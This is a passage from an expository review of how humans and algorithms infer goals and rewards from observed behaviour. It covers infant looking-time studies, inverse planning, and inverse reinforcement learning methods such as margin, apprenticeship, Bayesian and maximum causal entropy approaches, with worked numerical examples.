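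It is harder to tell what the infants attribute to the circle. Csibra and Gergely contrast two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." They admit that the looking times fit both. The teleological stance requires only the first answer, and Csibra and Gergely think that infants start there and add desires and beliefs later, when they meet behaviour that reality can't explain, such as pretending or acting on a mistake. To separate the two possibilities, they proposed giving the same kind of test to autistic children, who have difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If inferring goals is a separate ability from attributing mental states, these children should pass.

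The maze models are equally neutral, because their agent always knows the layout and the observer needs no separate representation of the agent's beliefs. The food-truck experiments do require one, but they tested only adults, and Baker and colleagues leave open when children begin to make such inferences.

### The naive utility calculus

An infant who expects the shortest path understands something about effort. It doesn't follow that the infant can use effort to find out how much an agent wants something. Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, presents that kind of inference as the basis of everyday psychology. The naive utility calculus is the theory that people assume others choose the action with the greatest utility, where

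utility = reward of the goal − cost of the action,

and that the cost depends on both the agent and the situation. Inverse planning already contains this idea, since every step in the mazes had a cost. The calculus adds the claim that people keep rewards and costs apart and can infer either from behaviour.

To predict what someone will do when circumstances change, an observer has to separate how much the person values each option from how hard it is to get. Suppose a man values an apple at 3 and a banana at 5, but the apple is on the table and the banana is in a shop, and the trip there subtracts 4 from the banana's value. He eats the apple, because 3 is more than the 1 left for the banana. An observer who concluded that he prefers apples would wrongly predict that he'd still choose the apple if there were also a banana on the table.

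In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants make this inference. In their first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character with two other characters as targets. It would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the first target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the second. If the three jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort and staying put is worth 0, an agent that never makes mistakes must value the first target at between 1 and 2 units and the second at between 2 and 3. The character accepted and refused each target equally often, with the same expressions of interest, so the infants could not tell which it preferred from its expressions or by counting its choices.

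Then the barriers disappeared and the character approached one of the two targets. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the target it had worked less for, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. One would expect this result if the infants had inferred which target the character valued more and were surprised when it chose the other one.

Higher jumps are also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to speed or distance. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 infants, using ramps of different steepness, and a third with 32, using trenches of different widths that the character had to jump across. The ramps ruled out path length, and the trenches ruled out height. The infants looked longer at the lower-value choice in both experiments. Across all three experiments, the 80 infants looked at the lower-value choice for an average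 of 27.0 seconds and the higher-value choice for 21.6. They might still have been using a rule such as "agents like what they overcome bigger hindrances for", but a rule that covers barriers, slopes and gaps is close to a concept of cost.

The looking times show only an order of preference, not whether an infant thinks one target slightly better or far better, so they don't test the model's exact probabilities as the adult ratings do. Liu and colleagues also compared computational models of these and earlier infant findings, and only the model with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all the findings. They cite earlier models built on the same assumptions that predicted the judgements of adults and older children. In the food-truck study with adults, the no-cost model, which left out effort, was worse at predicting both desire and belief. Whether infants weigh other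 costs, such as risk or mental effort, is still unknown.

### Is inverse planning a theory of the mind?

One objection is that researchers set the model's parameters after seeing the answers. In the maze experiments, the best-fitting β was 2.0 for current goals, 0.5 for past goals and 5.0 for predictions. These values describe very different agents. An action whose Q-value is 1 below the best is 0.61 times as likely as the best action when β is 0.5, and less than a hundredth as likely when β is 5. The fitted probability that the goal changes at each step also rose from 0.25 in Experiment 1 to 0.65 in Experiment 2, which would mean a new goal about every step and a half.

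Baker and colleagues suggest reasons for the differences. For example, they had told participants in Experiment 2 that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and judging in hindsight may be harder. Cross-validation shows that the models were not just overfitting the ratings, and a wide range of parameter values gave nearly the same fit. But neither result would have let anyone predict the parameter values for a new experiment.

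The choice between changing goals and stops raises the same worry, because a different model matched participants best in Experiment 3, but here there is a better reply. Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of the paths participants saw under each model. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the participants, as should happen if people work out from the behaviour itself what kind of goals to expect.

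A second worry is that the worlds are tiny and the experimenters gave participants information they would normally have to infer. They told participants that the dots were agents with goals, and the food-truck animations marked the area the student could see. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) went somewhat further by showing its 200 participants only a single frozen moment. In one task, someone had been spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm went off. Participants judged from the abandoned blocks what the word was and which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in this task, which had no maze and no visible movement. The puzzle still had a short list of possible words, whereas someone watching a stranger in a kitchen has no list of possible goals.

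Solving a planning problem for every goal is slow, but people judge quickly. In the same work, Baker and colleagues answer that their theory describes what people compute and leaves open how they compute it. An observer could, for instance, estimate the student's desires first and then use them to work out his beliefs, without considering every combination. This answer reconciles the theory with the speed of people's judgments, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any mental process that gave similar answers would be acceptable.

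Chandra and colleagues proposed a faster way to infer a goal from a single moment. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that didn't pass through the observed position, which took more than 300,000 simulations per goal in a grid of 49 squares. The new method starts from the observed position and traces plausible paths backwards, much as computer graphics programs trace light from the camera back to its source. Ten samples per goal were enough for a good approximation in the simple grid. With the blocks, ten samples left an average error of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement with the model's own long-run answer and 1 is complete disagreement. The method makes fast inverse planning more plausible, but no experiment has yet shown that people infer goals this way.

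Simple cues remain a serious alternative explanation for everyday cases. Since the last-move rule usually gives the right answer, people could rely on it most of the time and think about plans only when a path looks odd. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that a quick, learned process might approximate the full calculation. The gap mazes and the hidden carts show that people can go beyond simple cues, but not how often they do.

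Evidence from behavioural economics suggests that people often choose irrationally. Baker and colleagues can reply that their theory concerns what observers expect. Demonstrations of irrational choice are striking because they are counter-intuitive, which suggests that people expect others to be rational. But the dots in the mazes had no goals, so the experiments measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether the goals either inferred were correct. If observers assume too much rationality, a model that matches them perfectly will repeat their mistakes.

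Inverse planning is compatible with two accounts of how observers infer goals, so even a perfect match between the model and people's judgments would not decide between them. Observers might use a theory of how agents choose, or they might imagine themselves in the agent's place and simulate the result with their own planning. The 2009 paper proposes measuring how each observer plans in a situation and checking whether inverting that person's own policy predicts how they interpret others. If it does, simulation becomes more likely.

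Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (September 2026) that no single model of the kind tested so far can be a person's theory of mind, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. The food-truck model, for example, describes one student on one campus. It includes facts about walls, which have nothing to do with minds, and its fixed set of variables cannot represent a second student who wonders what the first is looking for. Yet people understand such situations without learning a new theory for each.

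Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is more like a small programming language, specialised for describing agents, in which a person composes a new model for each situation. Their example, memo, is a language researchers already use to write models of social reasoning. Its basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and a programmer can nest them to describe what Alice thinks Bob wants. Facts about walls or trucks come from outside the language. The individual models would still be probabilistic, so the results from mazes and food trucks would still support them, but those results don't yet show that people build their models from a common vocabulary. Studying children's development may offer a way to find out. Chandra and colleagues alter memo to represent a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs, so they can state exactly what the child would have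 to add to reason like an adult.

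## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

A few steps were enough to tell which of three places the walker was heading for. A driver on a highway has a destination too, but it explains little of how she steers, accelerates and brakes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the things drivers balance, such as keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb, going at a reasonable speed and not changing lanes too often. Drivers seldom know how they weigh these against one another. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they doubted they could write down a reward function for driving well.

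Researchers use IRL mainly to estimate such weights. They usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s),

where φ₁(s) to φ_k(s) are measurements of the state, such as speed or the gap to the next car, and each weight is how much the person cares about that feature. Inverse planning usually compares a few structured goals, often after a single episode. IRL usually needs many demonstrations, because one manoeuvre changes several features at once and leaves their separate weights unclear. Demonstrations can be cheap, though. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that car manufacturers can learn from their customers' driving.

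The two methods are the same when every candidate reward function is a goal, so the observer who compared the walker's three possible destinations was doing both inverse planning and IRL. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) accordingly list Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 paper alongside IRL papers that use a reward function to describe a policy.

### Which reward functions make a policy optimal?

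In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the simplest case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy π and the person never makes mistakes. They asked which reward functions would make that policy optimal.

Suppose there are N states and the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the column of N rewards and V for the column of N values. Let P_a be the N × N table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a. Let P_π be the same kind of table for the actions that the policy picks. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

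V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the discounted chances of being in each state at each future step.

An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. R(s) is the same for every action there, and γ is a common positive factor, so only the expected value of the next state affects the comparison. The policy is therefore optimal if P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state and for every action. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

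(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves it by the same steps.

Suppose a house has a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen in a row. The resident can move one room towards the kitchen or one room towards the bedroom, and trying to go past either end leaves him where he is. He always heads for the kitchen and stays there. Let b, h and k be the rewards for a moment in the bedroom, hall and kitchen, with γ = 0.9. Then

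V(kitchen) = 10k, V(hall) = h + 9k, V(bedroom) = b + 0.9h + 8.1k.

His policy is optimal if, counting future rewards, the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall, and the hall at least as much as the bedroom. This means k ≥ h and 0.9k + 0.1h ≥ b. Both conditions hold for a resident who cares only about the kitchen (b = 0, h = 0, k = 1) and for one who likes the bedroom nearly as much as the kitchen (b = 0.8, h = 0, k = 1).

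A reward function that gives every state the same reward, such as zero, satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any behaviour. Every state then has the same value, so no action can improve on another and the left side of the condition is zero for every action.

Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that sets the observed policy apart most sharply. To measure this margin, they took the amount by which the observed action beats the best alternative in each state and added up these amounts over all states. In the house the sum is

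2 × (V(kitchen) − V(bedroom)) = 3.8k − 1.8h − 2b.

Doubling every reward would double this margin, so the problem has no solution unless the rewards are limited. Slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions, an upper bound on the rewards and a penalty of λ times their total absolute size. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. Finding the best reward function is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

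If rewards in the house must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the widest margin comes from a reward of 1 in the kitchen and −1 in both other rooms. With a penalty of λ = 3, the kitchen's reward stays at 1 and the other two become 0, so the reward function describes a goal. With λ = 4, the reward is zero everywhere. All three reward functions fit the resident's behaviour equally well.

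Margin methods also have difficulty with inconsistent people. Suppose a traveller takes a flat route on 80 per cent of trips and a hilly one on the other 20 per cent. An observer who assumes he never makes mistakes would conclude that the two routes are equally good and that hills do not matter to him. The observer would conclude the same if he took each route half the time. Rawat and Rust describe a 2006 refinement by Ratliff and colleagues that requires a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration. The demonstration must still score higher than every alternative under one reward function, which is too strict when behaviour is noisy or the feature list omits something the person cares about.

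### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to perform as well as an expert, and they found that it could do so without knowing the expert's weights. Their method uses feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of the features under a policy:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

If the reward is w·φ(s), the expected total reward is w·μ(π), since the weights are the same at every step. Two policies with the same feature expectations μ therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

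The result also holds approximately. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose an apprentice's policy π comes within a distance ε of them. For any weights w whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1, the difference between the apprentice's total reward and the expert's is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The apprentice's performance is therefore within ε of the expert's under every linear reward function of that size, including the unknown true one.

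An apprentice can match the expert's average features and still behave very differently. Suppose an expert cyclist always rides 12 kilometres and climbs 3 hills. An apprentice tosses a coin each morning and rides either 10 kilometres with 5 hills or 14 kilometres with 1 hill, so he also averages 12 kilometres and 3 hills. If the reward is −1 per kilometre and −2 per hill, both cyclists expect a total of −18. Their expected totals differ if the true penalty for hills is the square of their number, because the expert then loses 9 for hills and the apprentice loses 13 on average. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features leave out part of the true reward, the apprentice's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest resulting error in any state's reward.

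Their algorithm finds a matching policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Finally, the apprentice mixes the policies as the cyclist did, picking one at random at the start of each trip. It sets the probability of each policy so that the mixture's feature expectations come within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and that the number of rounds it needs depends on the number of features, k, not on the number of states.

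The same is true of the number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12,000. The bound covers the worst case, and an error of 1 is fairly generous here, since a reward of at most 1 per step can add up to no more than 10. The weights in step 2 are only a means of finding the next policy. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward function.

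### A probability for each reward function

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical set of demonstrations contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In one of their examples, the expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states, including itself. A high reward in any of the three would explain this behaviour. They therefore gave every reward function a prior probability and updated it with Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does for goals.

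The likelihood again comes from the softmax rule, applied to Q*(s, a), the Q-value under reward function R if the expert acts optimally after action a. This rule allows the expert to make mistakes, so we no longer have to conclude that a traveller who takes the flat route four times out of five is indifferent to hills.

The prior represents what the observer expects reward functions to look like. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no particular expectations, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero, when most states probably don't matter. For planning problems they suggest a Beta prior, under which each state's reward is likely to be near the bottom or top of the range and unlikely to be in between. This makes reward functions with a few highly rewarded states likely, which fits a person with a goal. An observer with this prior is close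 to doing inverse planning, except that every state is a possible goal, so the possible goals don't have to be listed in advance.

Even a small problem has too many possible reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as raising the kitchen's reward a little. If the new reward function has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves to it. If the new one is half as probable as the old one, the algorithm moves with probability 1/2 and otherwise keeps the old one. Over many steps, the share of time the algorithm spends at each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability. The algorithm needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute the sum used to normalize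 them.

Each proposal changes the Q-values, and recomputing them from scratch means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk saves work by storing the current optimal policy. For a fixed policy the values are (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, as in Ng and Russell's derivation, so the algorithm can update them with little computation and plans again only when another action becomes better.

A posterior gives more information than the single most probable reward function, which may be untypical when several quite different ones fit. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's penalised method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, if the expert's whole policy is known and optimal. The penalty that turned the resident's reward function into a goal is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

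The posterior mean is often a better choice, and an apprentice who wants the best expected performance can plan with it as if it were the true reward function. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function. The resulting policy may still do very badly under some reward functions that the evidence leaves open, but someone who has the whole posterior can check for this and choose a more cautious policy.

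Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were two programs that planned imperfectly, one because it had not finished learning and the other because it looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. Neither program erred in the way the softmax rule describes, so the method worked in these problems despite some mismatch between the assumed and actual planners.

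### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng's matching condition does not determine which one to choose. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) chose the one with the highest entropy, to assume as little as possible about the person beyond the observed features. Entropy is the average of −log p over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

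The causal entropy of a policy is the expected discounted total of −log π(a|s) over a whole episode. It is causal because each action's probability depends only on what the person knows at the time, and not on how things turn out later. The problem is then to maximise

H(π) = expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t)

subject to the constraint that the policy's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's. The features here may depend on actions as well as states, so they are written φ(s, a).

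To solve it, give each feature's constraint a multiplier and write θ for the list of multipliers. Apart from a term that does not depend on the policy, the quantity to maximise becomes

expected value of Σ γᵗ [θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)].

The multipliers play the part of reward weights. The person in the model earns θ·φ for each action, plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

Now work backwards from the last step. In state s, the best action probabilities maximise Σ π(a|s)[θ·φ(s, a) − log π(a|s)] while adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so θ·φ(s, a) − log π(a|s) has to be the same for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), and the maximum is log Σ exp(θ·φ(s, a)). One step earlier the calculation is the same, except that each action also leads to a state with a value of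 this kind. The general solution is

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with a log of summed exponentials, which is slightly higher than the maximum. The last line is the softmax rule with β = 1, and a different β would only rescale the weights. Ziebart and his colleagues derived the softmax rule from the matching constraint, while Ramachandran and Amir assumed it. Economists derive the same equations by assuming preferences that the observer can't see.

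The Q-values differ slightly from those of Bayesian IRL. For example, suppose that at a fork, the left road leads straight to town, while the right road forks again into two roads to town, and all three routes have the same total reward. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, left and right have equal Q-values, so the left route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. In the soft equations, the second fork adds log 2 to the value of going right, so all three routes have probability 1/3. Rawat and Rust call the first result label bias, because routes with fewer forks become more probable even though their reward is no higher. It would still be the better prediction for a traveller who chooses one road at a time without thinking about the forks ahead.

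To find the weights, a computer repeats three operations:

- In the backward pass, it starts at the last step and applies the soft Bellman equations until it reaches the first. This gives the policy for the current weights.
- In the forward pass, it starts from the probabilities of the initial states and uses that policy to compute how likely each state and action is at each later step. Adding up the features with these probabilities, discounted, gives the expected features.
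- It then changes the weights in proportion to the observed features minus the expected features.

If the demonstrators took more flat roads than the model predicts, the method raises the weight on flatness. It stops adjusting the weights when the predicted and observed totals match, which is the constraint it started from.

The difference between observed and expected features is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which the demonstrations become more probable fastest. This is easiest to see when actions have certain results and γ = 1. The log-probability of each action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals θ·φ(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). When we add these up along a route, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

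log-likelihood = θ·(observed feature totals) − V(s₀).

The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is the observed totals. The derivative of V(s₀) is the expected totals, because the derivative of log Σ exp Q(s, a) is the average of the Q-values' derivatives, weighted by the action probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show that the result also holds when actions have chance outcomes, given enough demonstrations. They add that the likelihood version still makes sense when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, although the entropy argument no longer justifies it.

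An earlier version of the method, described in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximised the entropy of whole routes. The two versions are equivalent when each action has only one possible result. Otherwise, the earlier one counts the randomness of the world as well as the person's, which makes gambling look attractive. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 1, while a shortcut has an even chance of a reward of 2 or of −10. The earlier version gives each possible journey a probability proportional to its chance of occurring times the exponential of its reward. It therefore predicts that the traveller will take the shortcut 58 per cent of the time, as though he could count on being lucky. The soft Bellman equations use the shortcut's average reward of −4 and put the probability below 1 per cent.

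Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy, used to predict what a person will do, has the smallest worst-case log loss across all ways of acting that would produce the observed feature expectations. Log loss is −log of the probability assigned to what the person actually does.

The maximum causal entropy method was tested on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstration flights of 100 steps each. The flights were generated by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. A margin method learned a cost function that led to poor control, because no optimal flight under any cost function had the same features as the noisy demonstrations. Under the true cost, the maximum causal entropy controller always performed at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. That result depends partly on the task, because the true cost was a quadratic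 function of the state and action, and the method matched the demonstrations on exactly the quantities that determine this cost.

### A traveller who prefers flat roads

A single choice illustrates the method. The traveller from the margin example picks between a flat route and a hilly route that are otherwise alike. The only feature is flatness, which is 1 for the flat route and 0 for the hilly one, and its weight is θ. He takes the flat route on 80 per cent of trips, so the observed feature total averages 0.8 per trip.

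In the backward pass, the Q-values are θ for the flat route and 0 for the hilly one, and the model's probability of the flat route is e^θ / (e^θ + 1). In the forward pass, the expected feature total is this same probability. Starting from θ = 0, the model expects 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding this to the weight gives θ = 0.3, at which the model expects 0.57 and the gradient is 0.23. The steps continue until

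e^θ / (e^θ + 1) = 0.8, so e^θ = 4 and θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The weight is the logarithm of the odds, which are 4 to 1 in favour of the flat route.

The weight of 1.39 for a flat road means little until it is compared with another weight. Suppose that when two routes are equally flat and one is 10 minutes shorter, the traveller takes the shorter one 73 per cent of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 1, so each extra minute has a weight of about −0.1. A flat road therefore offsets about 14 extra minutes. An observer can use the two weights to predict a choice that nobody has seen the traveller make. If the flat route takes 20 minutes longer than the hilly one, its total relative to the hilly route is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so he should take it about 35 per cent of the time.

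The estimate of 1.39 would be the same after 8 flat trips out of 10 as after 80 out of 100, but a Bayesian observer would be more certain of the weight after 100 trips. If the observer starts by treating every probability of taking the flat route as equally likely, then after 10 trips there is a 95 per cent chance that the weight lies between about −0.1 and 2.7, so the traveller might not mind hills at all. After 100 trips the range narrows to about 0.9 to 1.9.

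### Larger problems

For years, researchers could infer a range of plausible reward functions only for small problems. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods based on maximum causal entropy, which give a single estimate of the reward function, had already learned to control simulated robots. PolicyWalk, a sampling algorithm for Bayesian IRL, avoids some planning, but it must plan again whenever the optimal policy changes, and sampling slows down as the number of unknown rewards grows.

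Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove most of the planning by looking for Q-values first. Computing Q-values from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from Q-values takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′), where the maximum is over a′.

The likelihood depends only on Q-values, so QVIRL keeps a probability distribution over Q-values and converts it into one over rewards when needed. It also replaces sampling with variational inference, which assumes a convenient shape for the distribution, here a Gaussian, and adjusts it to fit as closely as possible. A neural network outputs the mean and spread of each Q-value and how the Q-values vary together.

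The assumed shape could make the posterior wrong, so Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones on 100 random grids of 64 squares. ValueWalk also works with Q-values but draws samples from the true posterior, which is accurate but slow. AVRIL, from 2021, is a fast variational method that keeps only a single estimate of each Q-value. Each method received five demonstrations of five steps. If a method's uncertainty is right, its 90 per cent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 per cent of the time. The last column scores each method's policy from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (optimal).

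| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

AVRIL is overconfident because it uses a single set of Q-values, which fixes a single policy and rules out many reward functions that would fit the data under a different policy. QVIRL has nearly the right amount of uncertainty overall, but it describes the worst cases less well. Bajgar and colleagues also used each posterior to choose a cautious policy that maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the possible reward functions. The cautious policy raised that average only from 49.0 to 49.7 for QVIRL, but from 59.9 to 62.1 for ValueWalk. The demonstrators in these grids were simulated agents that followed the softmax rule with β = 2, so the intervals were accurate for demonstrators who choose as the model assumes.

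QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. With 20 demonstrations from a trained program, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that gives only a single estimate. Other researchers still use sampling but have tried to speed it up. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes a method that runs the sampling in parallel on different parts of the data.

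An observer who knows which parts of the reward are still uncertain can ask for the most useful demonstration next. Someone studying the traveller would learn little from another choice between routes that differ only in hills, and more from one where the flat route takes 14 minutes longer. Bajgar and colleagues tested this with a 2025 rule that picks the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal most about the reward. On the grids, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk from up to 30 requested demonstrations, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task too large for ValueWalk, QVIRL learned substantially more from demonstrations it had chosen than from random ones.

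## Models of imperfect planning

QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were accurate for simulated agents that chose by the softmax rule, but people may not choose that way. Even the rule's defenders disagree about what someone is doing when they take the worse option. Other researchers have abandoned the rule and built models of planners with specific failings, such as giving in to temptation or looking only a few steps ahead.

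### Three explanations of one formula

The traveller from the previous section takes the flat road on 80 per cent of trips and the hilly one on the rest. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives these proportions if the flat road is worth 1.39 more to him than the hilly one. This doesn't explain why he sometimes takes the hilly road.

The person being observed may make random errors. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's confidence in an expert's ability to choose high-value actions. They assume that the expert tries to maximise reward, isn't experimenting to learn about the surroundings, and follows one policy throughout.

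A person who chooses unpredictably may like variety. In the soft Bellman equations of the maximum entropy method, he gets a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of his choices, as if he enjoyed being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, and point to a 2015 result by Matejka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. A person who investigates the options only as far as is worthwhile then chooses by the softmax rule, though the result covers only single choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists a similar justification from thermodynamics, in which agents use energy to work out which option is best.

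Or he may have reasons that the observer can't see. In Rust's model, each action carries a hidden extra reward ε(a), which the person knows, and he always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The traveller might go over the hill whenever he wants to call on a friend who lives there. If the hidden rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/β, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and so

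P(flat) = P(ε_hilly − ε_flat < Q_flat − Q_hilly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_flat − Q_hilly))).

This is the softmax rule again, but β now measures how much the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust admit that economists assume independent draws from one period to the next largely to keep the computation manageable. The assumption would fail if the friend fell ill and the traveller visited him every day for a fortnight.

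The three explanations predict the same choices but imply different average rewards for the traveller. With the reward for the hilly road set to 0, the averages per trip are as follows.

| Explanation | Choosing as he does now | Always taking the flat road |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Taste for variety | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Hidden reasons | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The last two rows agree because the traveller's average hidden reward equals the entropy of his choices, which is the bonus he would get from a taste for variety. Under the Gumbel assumption, the hidden reward of the action a person chooses is, on average, −log of that action's probability, divided by β. For the traveller this is 0.22 on days when he takes the flat road and 1.61 on days when he takes the hilly one, which averages 0.50 over all his trips.

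A friend who persuaded him never to take the hilly road would leave him 0.28 better off per trip if he errs at random, but 0.22 worse off if he likes variety or has hidden reasons. The friend couldn't tell which explanation is right by watching him choose between the two roads, because the choice probabilities are the same in every case.

### Hard and soft Q-values

Over several steps, the explanations also start to predict different behaviour, because they put different values on future choices. Take a junction where the best action is worth 0 and the only other action is worth −2, with β = 1. Ramachandran and Amir use ordinary, or "hard", values, which assume perfect choices from the next step on, so arriving at the junction is worth 0. A person who expects to make softmax errors there, as in Baker's thesis, values it at 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24. The soft value is

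V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) = log(e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13.

It is above 0 because a second option adds variety, or a chance that something will suit him better that day. With n equally good options, the soft value exceeds the hard one by (log n)/β, which approaches 0 as β grows.

At the fork described earlier, where one road leads left and two lead right, this bonus gave each of the three equally good routes a probability of 1/3, while hard values gave the left one 1/2. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out two odd consequences of hard values. First, predictions depend on the direction of travel. If the three roads leave town from the same square, each has a probability of 1/3 on the return journey, although the routes are the same. Second, the best route need not be the most probable. If the left road is worse than the others by 0.5, hard values still give it the highest probability,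 at 38 per cent compared with 31 for each of the others. Soft values give it 23 per cent and the others 38 each.

The same work compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. Each model learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. The soft model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 77.3 per cent for the hard model. The soft model also assigned almost three times as much probability, on average, to the routes the drivers actually took. However, taxi drivers know the whole road network, and the hard model might be better at predicting the routes of newcomers to Pittsburgh.

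Soft values have their own defect, which is that they can be infinite. For example, the walker might be in a large, open grid of streets where each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. With β = 1, wandering in a random direction earns him a bonus of log 4 ≈ 1.39 per step, which outweighs the −1, so he does best by never arriving and his value is infinite. According to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this can happen even when every reward is negative, but not with weights that the method has fitted to trips that end. In this grid, any β above 1.39 makes the bonus too small to offset the −1.

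### How β changes an inference

Hard Q-values are enough for the walker's first step. He stands at the corner, with the café to the east, the library to the north and the park between them. He steps east, and the observer's conclusion depends on β.

| β | Café | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

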